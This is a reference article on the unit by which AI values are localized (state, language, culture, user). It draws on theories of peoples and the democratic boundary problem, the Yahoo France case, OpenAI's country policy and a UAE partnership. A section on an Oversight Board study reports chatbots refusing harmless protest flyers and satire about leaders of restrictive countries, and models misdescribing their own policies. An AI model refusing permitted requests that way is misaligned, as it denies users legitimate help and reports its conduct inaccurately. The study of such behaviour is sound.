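# Units of localization for AI values: jurisdiction, language, culture or individual user

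## How AI values are localized, and what counts as a people

Localization of AI values means adapting an AI system so that the values it expresses or follows vary by place, group or person. Companies such as OpenAI serve much the same models to users across the world, and those users disagree about religion, sexuality, the end of life and much else. A provider that wants to respect these disagreements has to choose a unit, the set of people who receive the same adaptation. The usual candidates are the residents of a state, the speakers of a language, the members of a culture, and the individual user.

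OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named several possible units within minutes in an interview with the American commentator Tucker Carlson on September 10, 2025. In the transcript from The Singju Post (2025), Altman first said ChatGPT should reflect the collective moral view of its users, then a weighted average of humanity's moral view. He connected the two by aiming at the user base for now and humanity eventually. Carlson then asked about an AI that opposed gay marriage, as Carlson said most Africans do. The question was about a population, but Altman answered about individuals, who he said should be free to hold that belief without the AI telling them they are wrong or immoral. When Carlson brought up assisted dying, with Canada as an example, Altman turned to national law. He said "in this country it'll behave this way" and could imagine ChatGPT laying out the legal options for a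 terminally ill adult.

Altman was thinking aloud and reserved the right to change his position, so it would be unfair to read his remarks as policy. The four targets differ on almost any contested question. The collective view of the user base would shift if ChatGPT gained users in India or lost them in Europe, even if nobody changed their mind. Humanity includes people who have never used ChatGPT. An individual user's view requires no averaging, and a country's law may be well ahead of its residents' opinions or well behind them. Altman also mentioned the default, which is how the system behaves when the user has set nothing. The provider must choose a unit for the default too, and has the least information there because the user has not said where they belong.

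"Humanity" is probably the least usable of these units. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that people's preferences overlap less as more people are counted, until only words like justice and welfare remain, which are too coarse to steer a system. On LaCroix's account, one can only ask whether a system is aligned for somebody. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) makes a related point, treating alignment as the political problem of finding principles that people widely consider fair, rather than discovering the true moral theory and programming it in.

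### Keys, units and peoples

Suppose a company announces a chatbot that respects Turkish values, and its servers check whether each request comes from an internet address in Turkey. The address is the key, the machine-readable signal that determines which adaptation a user gets. The unit is everyone who connects from Turkey. The Turks, whose values the company promises to respect, are on most views a people, meaning a group with a claim to govern itself, whether or not it has a state.

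These are easy to conflate, but each step from one to the next can fail separately. The key can misidentify users, since a tourist in Antalya has a Turkish IP address and a Turkish citizen using a foreign VPN does not. Even when the key works perfectly, the unit may not match a people. Residents of Turkey include Syrian refugees and millions of Kurds, but not Turkish citizens in Germany. And even a unit that matches a people exactly doesn't give them any part in choosing the values, which the company may have taken from a survey.

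Researchers often use the World Values Survey, a repeated cross-national opinion survey, as a yardstick for a country's values. A model whose answers match the survey's results for Turkey resembles the people who answered the survey there. This resemblance has some value, but it differs from authorization, roughly as an accurate opinion poll differs from an election.

### Where an adaptation can enter

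A provider can introduce local values at five points, and the choice limits which keys it can use.

The earliest stage at which a language model's values can be localized is its initial training on text. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) notes that the model reflects the values that predominate in that text, so a person from another culture may find its suggestions of little use. There is no user at this stage, and so no account or address to localize by. The model's values can vary only with features of the text that will also appear in prompts, mainly its language and any explicit mention of a place or group. A model may therefore answer differently in Arabic and in English without anyone having decided that it should.

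Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *LKValues* (2026) describes fine-tuning on Sri Lankan societal values. The method substantially improved Qwen models but did not carry over uniformly to Aya-Expanse, another multilingual model. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, list the material researchers have used to tune models toward a culture: answers to value surveys, synthetic text written to fit a value profile, and conversations or preference ratings from the community. Fine-tuning produces different versions of a model, and a separate mechanism has to route each user to one of them. It can use almost any information about the user, including an internet address, a nationality field in an account, or a school login.

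Hidden instructions are text that the provider or an app developer puts in front of the conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public document on how it intends its models to behave, calls OpenAI's own instructions of this kind system messages and acknowledges that users may not know they exist. It allows rules to vary with the product and with characteristics of the user, such as age. The provider can vary these instructions according to anything it knows when the conversation begins. Researchers use the same method when they name a country in the prompt. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) asked four models 101 questions derived from the World Values Survey, in seven languages and under thirteen country labels, to see whether the label moved the answers toward the country's survey results. Its design also shows a problem with localizing by language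 alone, since Arabic had to stand for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, English for Great Britain, Kenya and the United States, and the only French speakers were Canadian.

An output filter is a separate program that checks a finished answer and blocks or alters it before the user sees it. The user's location is the natural basis for choosing which filter to apply, because the demand for a filter usually comes from a state whose law applies within its own territory. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI committed to telling users when legal requirements lead it to omit something.

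The remaining basis for localization is saved user data (settings, stored memories and past conversations). This data is tied to an account, so the unit is one person, and the localization is called personalization. The *Model Spec* lets a user's history implicitly override some defaults, so a model can adapt to a user who never asked it to. Research on personalization builds on descriptions of what a person considers important. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) draws on a collection of 959 such profiles.

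These layers can combine in one answer. For example, a model that learned mostly from English text can follow a hidden instruction for the German market and adjust to the user's own history. When instructions conflict, the *Model Spec* ranks them from highest to lowest: root rules that nobody can override in conversation, OpenAI's system-level rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines that give way to context. A user can therefore override a local value set as a guideline, but not one set as a system-level rule.

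### One user in Berlin

A Kurdish woman living in Berlin might hold a Turkish passport but no German one, and write to a chatbot in English because she uses English at work. If she asks whether she ought to move back to look after her father, the answer depends on values, and each unit of localization would group her with different people.

| Key | Where it places her | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
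| IP address | Residents of Germany | Her citizenship, and any difference between her and her German neighbours |
| Stated nationality | Citizens of Turkey | Her life in Berlin, and the difference between Kurds and other citizens of Turkey |
| Prompt language | English speakers | Nearly everything, since she has no tie to an English-speaking country |
| Stated culture | Kurds | Her residence and citizenship, and the differences between Kurds from Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria |
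| Saved settings and history | Herself | The other people whose expectations bear on the question |

None of these rows contains a technical error. Her address is German and her prompt is in English. But each key records one fact about her, and the provider treats that fact as if it implied the others. That assumption more or less holds for a person who was born in Osaka, lives there and writes in Japanese.

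A designer might respond by combining keys. Yao and colleagues did this when they recruited more than 700 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They held that no single attribute shows cultural affiliation accurately, so they looked at seven: nationality, ethnicity, country of residence, length of residence, primary language, family background and self-reported identity. Participants qualified when the indicators together gave consistent evidence of lasting affiliation. This is a sensible way to build a clean sample. But the woman in Berlin would probably not qualify for any community under this rule, because her nationality, ethnicity and residence are each evidence for a different one. (This is an inference from the rule; Yao and colleagues do not discuss such a case.) Adding signals makes the assignment more certain for people whose signals agree, but for everyone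 else it mainly shows that they do not fit.

Her political rights don't match the table either. German law governs her daily life, but she can't vote in federal elections because she isn't a German citizen. She can vote in Turkish elections, for a parliament whose laws mostly don't apply to her. As a Kurd, she may also belong to a people without a state. Which of these groups, if any, has a claim to decide what values an AI system brings to her question depends on what makes a group a people.

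### What makes a group a people

International law affirms that peoples have a right of self-determination but does not define what a people is. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, both adopted in 1966, share a first article that begins "All peoples have the right of self-determination." Under this right, peoples freely determine their political status and pursue their economic, social and cultural development. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 12* (1984) describes self-determination as essential to guaranteeing individual rights effectively.

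However, neither covenant contains a test for being a people, and there is no register where a company could look up whether the Kurds are one. According to *Self Determination in Article 1 as Claimable Right*, the two covenants and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights are the only human rights treaties that proclaim the right to self-determination, and the scope for bringing a complaint about it is limited.

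Philosophers have tried to define what counts as a people. David Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, has long argued that the self in self-determination is the nation. In *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination* (2016), he describes a nation as a group whose members feel that they belong together and are glad of it. They share a history and a culture with its own values and symbols, usually in a place they think of as home. One argument for this view is that self-determination requires a collective agent, and people who share a national identity can see what is done in their name as partly their own work. Another is that democracy asks the losers of a vote to comply, and they are more willing to do so when they trust the other voters and feel solidarity with them. A third is that a nation's history gives it a claim to a particular stretch of land.

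Miller acknowledges several difficulties. The first, which bears on the woman in Berlin, is whether the Kurds are a nation or an ethnic group spread across four nations. Miller doesn't answer that question there. Nations also tend to present themselves as culturally uniform, so recent immigrants nominally share authorship of policies they may deeply oppose. And appeals to history can worsen a border dispute as easily as settle it. Miller thinks these problems have solutions. Maguire (2024), in *Self-Determination and the Value of Nationality*, argues for the nationalist conclusion on different grounds. On this account, co-nationals stand in an intrinsically valuable relationship, which gives them a presumptive claim against interference in their collective affairs.

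The main rival account defines a people by its shared political institutions. In the simplest version, which the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron takes from Kant, people who cannot avoid living side by side must submit to a common law, and the self-determining group is everyone under that law, whatever their culture. An IP address would identify a people of this kind fairly well, which may partly explain why localization by country seems so natural. Miller objects that this version cannot explain what is wrong with colonialism or annexation. If one state absorbs part of another and then governs it justly, the absorbed population simply becomes part of a new self-determining group. Similarly, if a chatbot's values depended on jurisdiction, someone would update the table that matches addresses to countries after an annexation, and the residents would begin to receive the annexing state's values.

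Anna Stilz, a political theorist who also draws on Kant, offers a version that answers this. In an interview with Morales-Gálvez, she says a state has legitimate jurisdiction over a territory only if it meets the conditions of rightful occupancy, basic justice and self-determination. Self-determination requires that people be able to affirm the institutions they live under as their joint project. Colonial subjects could not do this, however well their rulers administered them. On this view, willing political cooperation makes a group a people, even if its members differ in language, religion and customs. Miller doubts that the position is stable. He argues that either something cultural explains why these particular individuals cooperate, in which case the account relies on nationality after all, or the people is just whoever happens to affirm the regime, in which case every dissenter is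 a problem.

Each side seems to have found a real weakness in the other's account, but we can see what follows for AI without choosing between them. On Miller's account, the Kurds are at least a serious candidate because they share an identity across borders. On Stilz's account, the answer depends on which institutions Kurds can affirm as partly their own, which might differ between Turkey, Iraq and Berlin. Some units fail on both accounts. English speakers have no common institutions or national identity, and neither do ChatGPT's users, the unit that Altman named first. ChatGPT's users share terms of service but have no way to make decisions together.

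### Who may decide: the boundary problem

Suppose OpenAI tried to avoid the philosophical questions by holding a vote on how ChatGPT should discuss assisted dying in Germany. Somebody would first have to decide whether the voters should be German citizens, everyone who lives in Germany, German speakers (including Austrians and many Swiss), or only people with a ChatGPT account. If that decision were also put to a vote, somebody would still have to decide who could vote on it.

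The political theorist Frederick Whelan named this the boundary problem in 1983. It concerns who belongs to the demos, the people entitled to take part in a collective decision. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, uses the example of a referendum on Northern Ireland's future. The electorate might be Northern Ireland alone, the whole United Kingdom, or the Irish Republic as well, and a unionist and a nationalist could both be sincere democrats while rejecting each other's choice of electorate. Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot settle such disputes, because a method for group decisions presupposes the group. Robert Dahl, who had complained in 1970 that the great political philosophers almost totally neglected the question, also thought that democratic ideas give no definitive answer. Gabriel encounters the same regress when considering whether people could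 vote on principles for AI.

In the opening paper of Bowman's *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), Robert Goodin argues that geography was only ever a proxy for how much people deal with each other, which is the real reason to give them a common vote. In his account, neighbours dealt with each other more often, in more ways and with more certainty than strangers did, but the proxy gets worse as dealings at a distance multiply. Localizing an AI by IP address adds a second proxy, because the address is a rough sign of where someone is, and their location is itself only a rough sign of whom they share a political life with.

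Miller's essay in the same volume offers what may be the most useful tool here, a division of the boundary problem into three parts. Constituency concerns who takes part in deciding. Domain concerns where, and to whom, the decision applies. Scope concerns which issues the body may decide. Oxford's city council, for example, has authority over rubbish collection but not health services. In these terms, an AI provider that picks a key has fixed a domain but not yet a constituency. It can also easily get scope wrong, for instance by treating a group's authority over its school curriculum as if it extended to its members' private questions about their marriages.

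Two principles dominate the debate about constituency. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whom a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, grounds this in the intuition that a person without a say is at the mercy of forces over which they have little or no control. Arrhenius imagines a United States referendum on where to test a nuclear weapon. Fallout from one site would hit Americans, while fallout from the other, near the border, would hit only Mexicans. American voters choose the site near the border. Nothing undemocratic has happened if the citizens of the existing state are automatically the right electorate, but the all-affected principle would give Mexicans a say. For AI, *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes an approach in which everyone affected by a system's alignment,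 directly or indirectly, would determine the constraints on it.

The main objection to the all-affected principle is that it gives far too many people a say. In Robert Nozick's example, a woman has four suitors. Her choice affects each of them deeply, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, extends the point from individuals to groups. Harvard turned down 35,315 applicants in 2016. All of them had a great deal at stake, but they had no claim to vote on its admissions policy. If the Navajo Nation is deciding whether its elementary schools should teach in Navajo or only in English, textbook sellers and English teachers have interests in the outcome, but the decision belongs to the Navajo. Weighting votes by how much each person stands to gain or lose does not help, since the suitors should not get even a small vote.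 Stilz concludes that a separate account of individual and collective autonomy rights actually determines who decides.

Arrhenius defends a form of the all-affected principle, but concedes that being sincerely distressed by what a neighbour reads should give a person no power over the neighbour's reading. So the principle has to cover only people who are "relevantly" affected, and the definition of "relevantly" has to include most of what Stilz means by autonomy rights. This matters for chatbots because much of the public anger about them concerns what they tell other people.

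Under the all-subjected principle, the demos consists of everyone whom the decision binds. This looks narrower than the all-affected principle, and it fits the feeling that a law you must obey is different from a neighbour's choice that only leaves you worse off. Critics reply that it is not narrow. Goodin observes that states now make laws against terrorism and drug trafficking that apply to conduct anywhere on earth, so nearly everybody is formally subject to nearly every state. Miller thinks this stretches the word, and that the subjection that matters is the kind that actually shapes a person's life. That seems right, since American criminal law has little influence on how most people outside the United States live.

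Miller's own objection is harder to answer, at least for AI. The principle presupposes that somebody has already settled the domain, because one can ask who is subject to a body's decisions only after the body has a territory or a membership to rule over. With a localized chatbot, the company settles the domain when it chooses the key. If it keys on German addresses, people in Germany are subject to the German version, and polling them about that version assumes that Germany was the right unit. It is also unclear how far a chatbot's values bind anybody, since there is no legal penalty for ignoring its advice. The answer depends partly on the type of adaptation. A default that a user can change with a sentence barely subjects her to anything, while a system-level rule that she can neither see nor override is much closer to law, especially if her school or employer chose the chatbot for her.

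Miller proposes favouring units that are likely to work well as democracies instead of looking for a single principle. Their members should have a roughly equal chance of influence over a series of decisions, and enough solidarity to look for outcomes that everyone can accept. A group in which the same majority always wins fails on equality even if it counts every vote correctly, and a cultural minority inside a state-sized unit risks being permanently outvoted in this way.

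### Three questions for every unit

Demoicracy (from the plural, *demoi*) is one way to avoid choosing between a single demos and many separate ones. Its best-known advocate is Kalypso Nicolaïdis, a scholar of the European Union. In a demoicracy, several peoples govern together without becoming one. A worldwide AI system with a common core and separate adaptations for each people would resemble this. But a demoicracy gives votes, vetoes or opt-outs to peoples, which requires first knowing which peoples there are. Unless the Kurds were counted as a people, for example, their views would be included only as part of Turkey's, Iraq's, Iran's and Syria's.

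None of these theories was made for chatbots, and none gives a ready test for a unit of localization. The three questions below are this reference's own test for judging units, drawn from those theories. A unit may do well on one question and badly on another.

To check whether the key identifies the right people, one compares those who receive an adaptation with the members of the group it is meant for, and counts both the outsiders who are included and the members who are left out. Of the three questions, this is the only one that better engineering could settle, and only where membership is clear to begin with, which it isn't for the woman in Berlin.

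A group can decide together if it has any procedure, such as a parliament, a council or a religious assembly, for choosing one set of values over another and later changing its mind. This is a more modest test than Miller or Stilz would apply. Miller would look for trust and a common identity, and Stilz for institutions that the members can affirm as their own. If the group has no such procedure, the provider chooses on its behalf, even if it consults a survey.

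The all-subjected principle would give a vote to everyone subject to the result. Letting them contest the result is a weaker requirement, but Stilz allows that it can sometimes work better. Where one population would simply outvote another, as when Peruvian factories pollute Bolivian air, a commission that hears the people affected and lets them appeal may reach a fairer result than a ballot. LaCroix likewise gives institutions the task of determining how affected communities can contest or reshape decisions about an AI system. To object, a user must be able to find out that an adaptation exists and which group it has put her in, and she needs someone to complain to who has the power to change it.

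## Localizing by jurisdiction

Localizing by jurisdiction means giving the same version of an AI system to everyone in the territory where a state's law applies. Online services have done something similar for decades, mostly because film rights and gambling laws differ between countries, so an AI provider can use the same methods for locating users. A state also has a legislature and courts, which the speakers of a language do not. How much these advantages help depends on how accurately a provider can identify a state's residents and how the state uses its power over them.

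### How a service infers a country

A chatbot service can find out where a user is by looking up the IP address that arrives with every message, which the server uses to send its reply. The address doesn't name a country, but international registries allocate addresses to internet providers in blocks, and specialist companies keep databases that match each block to a place.

*Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) compared four such databases with known positions in 175 countries. Depending on the database, the median error was 3 to 16 kilometres for fixed connections such as home broadband and 179 to 207 kilometres for mobile networks. Failure rates ranged from 9 to 20% in Europe and from 66 to 72% in Africa. The errors seem to arise mainly because the databases work with large blocks of addresses, and about 70% of mobile blocks span more than 100 kilometres. These figures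 measure distance, so they don't show how often a database puts someone in the wrong country. An error of 200 kilometres would still put someone in the middle of Brazil in the right country, but it could put someone in Luxembourg well inside Germany, France or Belgium.

Satellite internet makes it even harder to locate users. Starlink traffic joins the public internet at one of about 65 publicly known sites, which may be thousands of kilometres from the customer. *StarLoc* (2026) reports that services locating users by these sites are off by an average of between 275 and 2,203 kilometres, and that some users get the content and access rules of the wrong region. It proposes including a rough location in the user's IP address, which cut the average error to about 6 kilometres. Engineers can therefore fix part of the problem if network operators cooperate.

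Localizing by IP address works less well when users travel or hide their location. A virtual private network (VPN) relays traffic through a server elsewhere, so the service sees only that server's address. Some people use a VPN to get around a restriction, but an office worker in Dubai can also appear to be in London because the company network connects to the internet there. Mobile operators usually route a roaming customer's data through the home network, so a Polish tourist's phone in Dubai tends to appear to be in Poland. When she joins the hotel Wi-Fi, it appears to be in the United Arab Emirates, and a chatbot localized by IP address could behave differently in the lobby than on the street. Location can also be misread near borders. The Emirati city of Al Ain adjoins Buraimi, in Oman, and a phone in one can connect to a mast in the other.

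Services can also use billing data, such as the country of a payment card, or an account region, which is the country a user chose when signing up or the one attached to their app store. These change less often than an IP address, but they can differ from the user's location. A Nigerian student in Manchester who pays with a Nigerian card has a British IP address and a Nigerian billing country. Both are correct, because the IP address roughly shows which country she is in and the card shows where she banks. If someone uses a free chatbot without an account, the service has only the IP address.

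### The Yahoo case

In 2000, a French court had to decide whether this kind of evidence was good enough to enforce a national law. Yahoo's American auction site listed Nazi memorabilia, which the French penal code banned from display in France. The League against Racism and Antisemitism and the French Union of Jewish Students sued, and in May the court ordered Yahoo to make the auctions impossible to reach. Yahoo replied that its servers were in the United States, that its auctions were mainly for Americans, that the First Amendment would block enforcement there, and that no technology could do what the court wanted.

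The judge, Jean-Jacques Gomez, asked three experts about the technology, including Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols. The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000), issued on November 20, reprints their report. The French association of internet providers had told the experts that 20.57% of connections went through providers whose addresses did not look French, which left about 79% that did. The association's members served 87% of people who went online from home. Multiplying 79% by 87% gives about 69%, which is presumably how the experts estimated that Yahoo could correctly identify some 70% of users in France.

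Many of the exceptions were ordinary customers, such as AOL's French subscribers, who appeared to be in Virginia because the company that ran AOL's network had its headquarters there. Large firms' private networks hid their employees' real locations, and "anonymizer" sites did the same for anyone who wanted it. For users with ambiguous addresses, two of the experts, Ben Laurie and François Wallon, proposed asking them to declare their nationality on their honour. They thought the two methods together would catch close to 90%.

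Cerf dissented on the declaration because users could lie, many would find the question intrusive, and it was unclear to him why people all over the world should have to answer it because of a French court order. The judge was not persuaded, noting that Yahoo already showed French-language advertisements to visitors from France and was unlikely to have spent money on targeting that did not work. Yahoo could also check where buyers wanted their purchases delivered. He gave the company three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs for each day of delay. In 2006 an American appeals court dismissed Yahoo's attempt to have the order declared unenforceable in the United States.

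The order switches between nationality and location without distinguishing them. The experts describe the people whom Yahoo must stop as those of French nationality or those connecting from French territory. The judge then treats a declaration of nationality as a declaration of geographical origin. But an Algerian student in Lyon and a French banker in New York each meet only one of the experts' criteria. The IP filter would catch the student, and an honest declaration of nationality would catch the banker. This did little harm in a case about auctions, but it matters more when the adaptation concerns values, because the banker may well have kept French values after leaving France.

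The judge also suggested that Yahoo could avoid the location problem by banning Nazi symbols altogether. Yahoo already refused to list human organs, drugs and live animals, he wrote, so this would cost the company very little. It would also have applied a French rule to everyone. A company that can't reliably locate its users and faces a daily fine has a good reason to do this. If several countries made such demands, the company would end up applying the strictest rule on each subject to the whole world. Localization by country is partly a way to avoid that outcome.

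### What OpenAI lets vary by country

On February 6, 2026, OpenAI set out how far a national version of its models may differ from the global one. The policy covers OpenAI for Countries, a programme for governments that cannot build a leading model themselves and want to adapt one. A localized system may speak with a local accent, follow local law and reflect "cultural norms and values". The first pilot is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, with local curricula.

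Some limits apply to every deployment. OpenAI says it will not let its models enable persecution or mass surveillance, or be used to erode participation in civic processes. For ChatGPT and its other direct consumer products, it also says localization may change the language or tone of an answer, but not the substance or the balance of the facts. Where the law requires an omission, these products should tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. OpenAI promises to identify any added information in the same way.

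The promise about facts seems hard to keep when the law requires ChatGPT to omit something. Suppose a country bans favourable discussion of same-sex relationships and a user there asks for the arguments on both sides of gay marriage. If ChatGPT leaves out the arguments in favour, the balance differs from what a user in Spain would get, even if a notice explains the omission. OpenAI deals with this more openly in the Model Spec, where it says localization should never override any principle above the level of a guideline, "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February policy repeats the rule without the exception. If the exception still holds, a government can change the substance of ChatGPT's answers only by passing a law.

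The notice is still useful because it lets a user tell whether an answer is short because there is little to say or because her government has forbidden ChatGPT to say more. She can then look elsewhere or complain to a legislator. However, the notice works best when a filter removes a passage from a finished answer, because the filter has a record of what it blocked. A model that learned during fine-tuning to avoid a subject may never produce the passage, which leaves nothing to report. OpenAI also pledges in *Our approach to the Model Spec* never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT. That pledge covers hidden instructions, so a slant introduced by fine-tuning would have to fall under the more general promise about facts.

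These extra promises apply only to consumer products. OpenAI encourages, but does not require, developers and organizations that run their own ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles. It reasons that anyone who wants a transparent version can use the consumer product. That is reasonable for an office worker with a phone, but it helps less when the state or an employer decides which version someone can use for a particular task.

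### The Emirates as a test case

On the day OpenAI published its policy, the news site Semafor reported that the company was working with G42, an AI conglomerate, on a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). The project would test the policy. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser.

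One of the two separate products is a fine-tuned model that OpenAI officials said was for the Emirati government's own use. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might come with content restrictions. One unnamed person who worked on it told Semafor that the UAE hopes it will project a political line consistent with the monarchy's, but that doesn't establish what OpenAI agreed to build.

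The other product is the ordinary global ChatGPT, which would stay available in the country and behave much as it does elsewhere, except where Emirati law prohibits content. OpenAI plans to tell users when that happens. Albergotti imagines a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where a user who asks about gay rights might get a message that the request violates the law.

Later news is mostly about other topics. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) describes four agreements signed in Abu Dhabi on November 2, 2026, with Altman present. They cover the state oil company, the emirate's sovereign investor, a government project, and a five-year plan to spread OpenAI's models through government, business and education. The article does not mention a fine-tuned chatbot with a political outlook, so it is unclear whether that version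 is in use, delayed or abandoned. An Abu Dhabi official told Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, that the partnership began early in the year, around when Semafor's report appeared.

The government project is a kind of localization too. It converts a set of Abu Dhabi's regulations into a form that AI systems can read and use to help officials check permit applications. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the project is already in use for food imports. Officials make the final decisions and can trace every assessment to the rule behind it. An importer who is denied a permit can at least find out which rule was responsible, but nobody could trace the effects of a general lean towards the monarchy's view of the world in this way.

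The United Arab Emirates is a hard case for localizing by jurisdiction because roughly nine in ten of its more than ten million residents are foreign nationals, many of them from South Asia and the Philippines. The government is also unelected, with the hereditary rulers of the seven emirates forming the highest federal authority. A Federal National Council advises them, and half its members are elected, but only by citizens whom the rulers have placed on the electoral roll.

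An Emirati IP address is a fairly good basis for applying Emirati law but a very poor one for expressing Emirati values, because it mostly identifies people who are not Emirati. OpenAI's announcement of an earlier partnership, quoted in Khaleej Times, promised access for "people across the country", meaning residents. If an adaptation is supposed to express Emirati values, about nine in ten of the people who receive it belong to some other group, and Emiratis studying in London don't receive it. An adaptation that only carries out Emirati law reaches roughly the right people, since the law binds an Indian nurse in Sharjah as much as it binds a citizen.

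The nurse chose to move to the Emirates, which gives her some reason to respect its customs in public, where other people have to live with what she does. It is a weaker reason to apply those customs to a conversation in Malayalam, on her own phone, about whether her sister in Kerala should leave her husband. The Emirati government has no evident interest in the answer and no knowledge of the family. The nurse is also subject to Emirati rules without any vote on them, which the all-subjected principle would count against the arrangement even if every rule were sensible.

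A ministry can fairly decide how its staff's software should talk, but the government's own chatbot raises a different concern if it spreads to people who have not chosen it. The five-year agreement includes schools, although nothing in the reports connects it to the fine-tuned version. A pupil whose school assigned her that version would get its political line without the guarantees that OpenAI attaches to the consumer product.

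### The country a user is in and the country a user asks about

In all these plans, a country's restrictions affect the people inside it. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) found signs that a country's restrictions also affect people outside it. The Board is the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta funds it through a trust but had no role in the research.

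The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. They chose five countries that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). They picked four targets in each, such as a named leader or the government in general. They sent every model seven requests about each target and repeated each request five times. Of these 14,000 requests, 13,524 produced a usable response. All requests were in English and came from an IP address in Australia, so none of the ten governments had jurisdiction over the person asking.

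| Request | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| A protest flyer or satirical limerick | 14% | 34% |
| A yes-or-no political opinion | 41% | 41% |
| A justification or satire involving violence | 94% | 92% |

Only the first row shows a real difference. After allowing for variation between models, countries and targets, the Oversight Board estimates that the odds of refusing a flyer or limerick were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive places. The confidence interval of 2.75 to 27.1 is very wide, probably because there were only ten places to compare, but even the low end is a substantial effect.

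Individual models differed widely from the average. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of these requests about permissive places and 59% about restrictive ones. It wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or Xi Jinping. Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% for permissive places and 30% for restrictive ones, while Grok 4 Fast never refused. Some of the other figures for single models are less reliable. Gemini 3 Flash has no refusals according to the paper's text, but 25% for Taiwan in a table, so the overall gap is safer to quote than most individual scores.

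Some refusals cited foreign law. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the Thai king because, according to its response, it could not violate lèse-majesté laws, which make insulting the monarch a crime. The Board warns that models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, and several models' responses described a general policy against criticizing world leaders that the models plainly did not follow. The refusal is therefore weak evidence that Gemini had learned Thai law and was applying it in Australia.

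The Board does not claim to know the cause, but lists as possibilities biases in the training text, side effects of the training that shapes a model's behaviour, deliberate restrictions, or some mixture. Its findings cover only the versions it tested and a small number of prompts. Tang (2026) asked several of the companies to comment for the Associated Press article *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, and none replied immediately.

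Two results suggest that the law does not fully explain the models' behavior. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting its president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against him that the researchers requested. Taiwan protects political speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. A model that simply followed each country's criminal code would do neither. The models may be reacting to how sensitive a subject looks in their training text, and that sensitivity may correlate with the law in many countries.

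The wording of the flyer request probably matters as well. It began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned and did not mention Australia. A model reading "There is a protest in Thailand. Make me a flyer" could reasonably guess that the user was in Thailand, where carrying the flyer might lead to prison. The opinion answers fit this guess. When models advised against protesting a restrictive government, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive ones. Refusals were also generally more common for flyers than for limericks, and the limerick request did not mention a protest. None of the prompts described the Board's example of a demonstrator in Brisbane who wants to protest against events in China. A model that knew the user was in Brisbane might have been more willing to help.

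Localization should therefore treat the country a user is in separately from the country she asks about. The first determines which state can lawfully restrict what a company delivers to her, and the second determines which facts belong in the answer. An Irish woman asking from Dublin about assisted dying in Switzerland needs an accurate account of Swiss law, and Switzerland has no authority over how ChatGPT words it. A restriction attached to the topic applies wherever users ask about it, so a government that punishes criticism at home gets some protection from criticism in Australia as well. IP addresses are an imperfect guide to location, but companies can use them to keep a restriction inside the border. The Oversight Board makes a related point about social media companies, which sometimes comply with a restrictive law by blocking a post in one country and leaving it up elsewhere.

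### The case for territory

One reason to localize by territory is to keep foreign restrictions out. Another is that people who live in the same place share its laws, whatever their language or religion. A landlord and a tenant in Lyon are under the same tenancy law. If each asks a chatbot who should pay for a broken boiler, they still have to reach some arrangement with each other, which is easier if both answers start from the same rules. The same goes for an employer and an employee, or for a doctor and a patient's family who disagree about when to stop treatment.

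The more important argument is about procedure. States are almost alone in having working institutions that can set a rule for everyone in a place, hear objections and change the rule. In the Yahoo case, the court held a public hearing with lawyers on both sides and a panel of experts, one of whom disagreed with the others. The judge gave written reasons, and Yahoo could appeal. Cerf thought the judge got the technology wrong, but it is clear who decided, on what grounds, and how to challenge the decision. A company that adjusts a model to match a national survey offers no such process to someone who thinks the result is wrong.

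The legislature's authority supports localizing by jurisdiction only on matters of law, and most of what people ask a chatbot about isn't a matter of law. No parliament has voted, for example, on how warmly ChatGPT should respond to a user who is thinking of leaving her church. A provider that infers a country's general outlook from its laws is guessing, and the guess doesn't have the legislature's authority.

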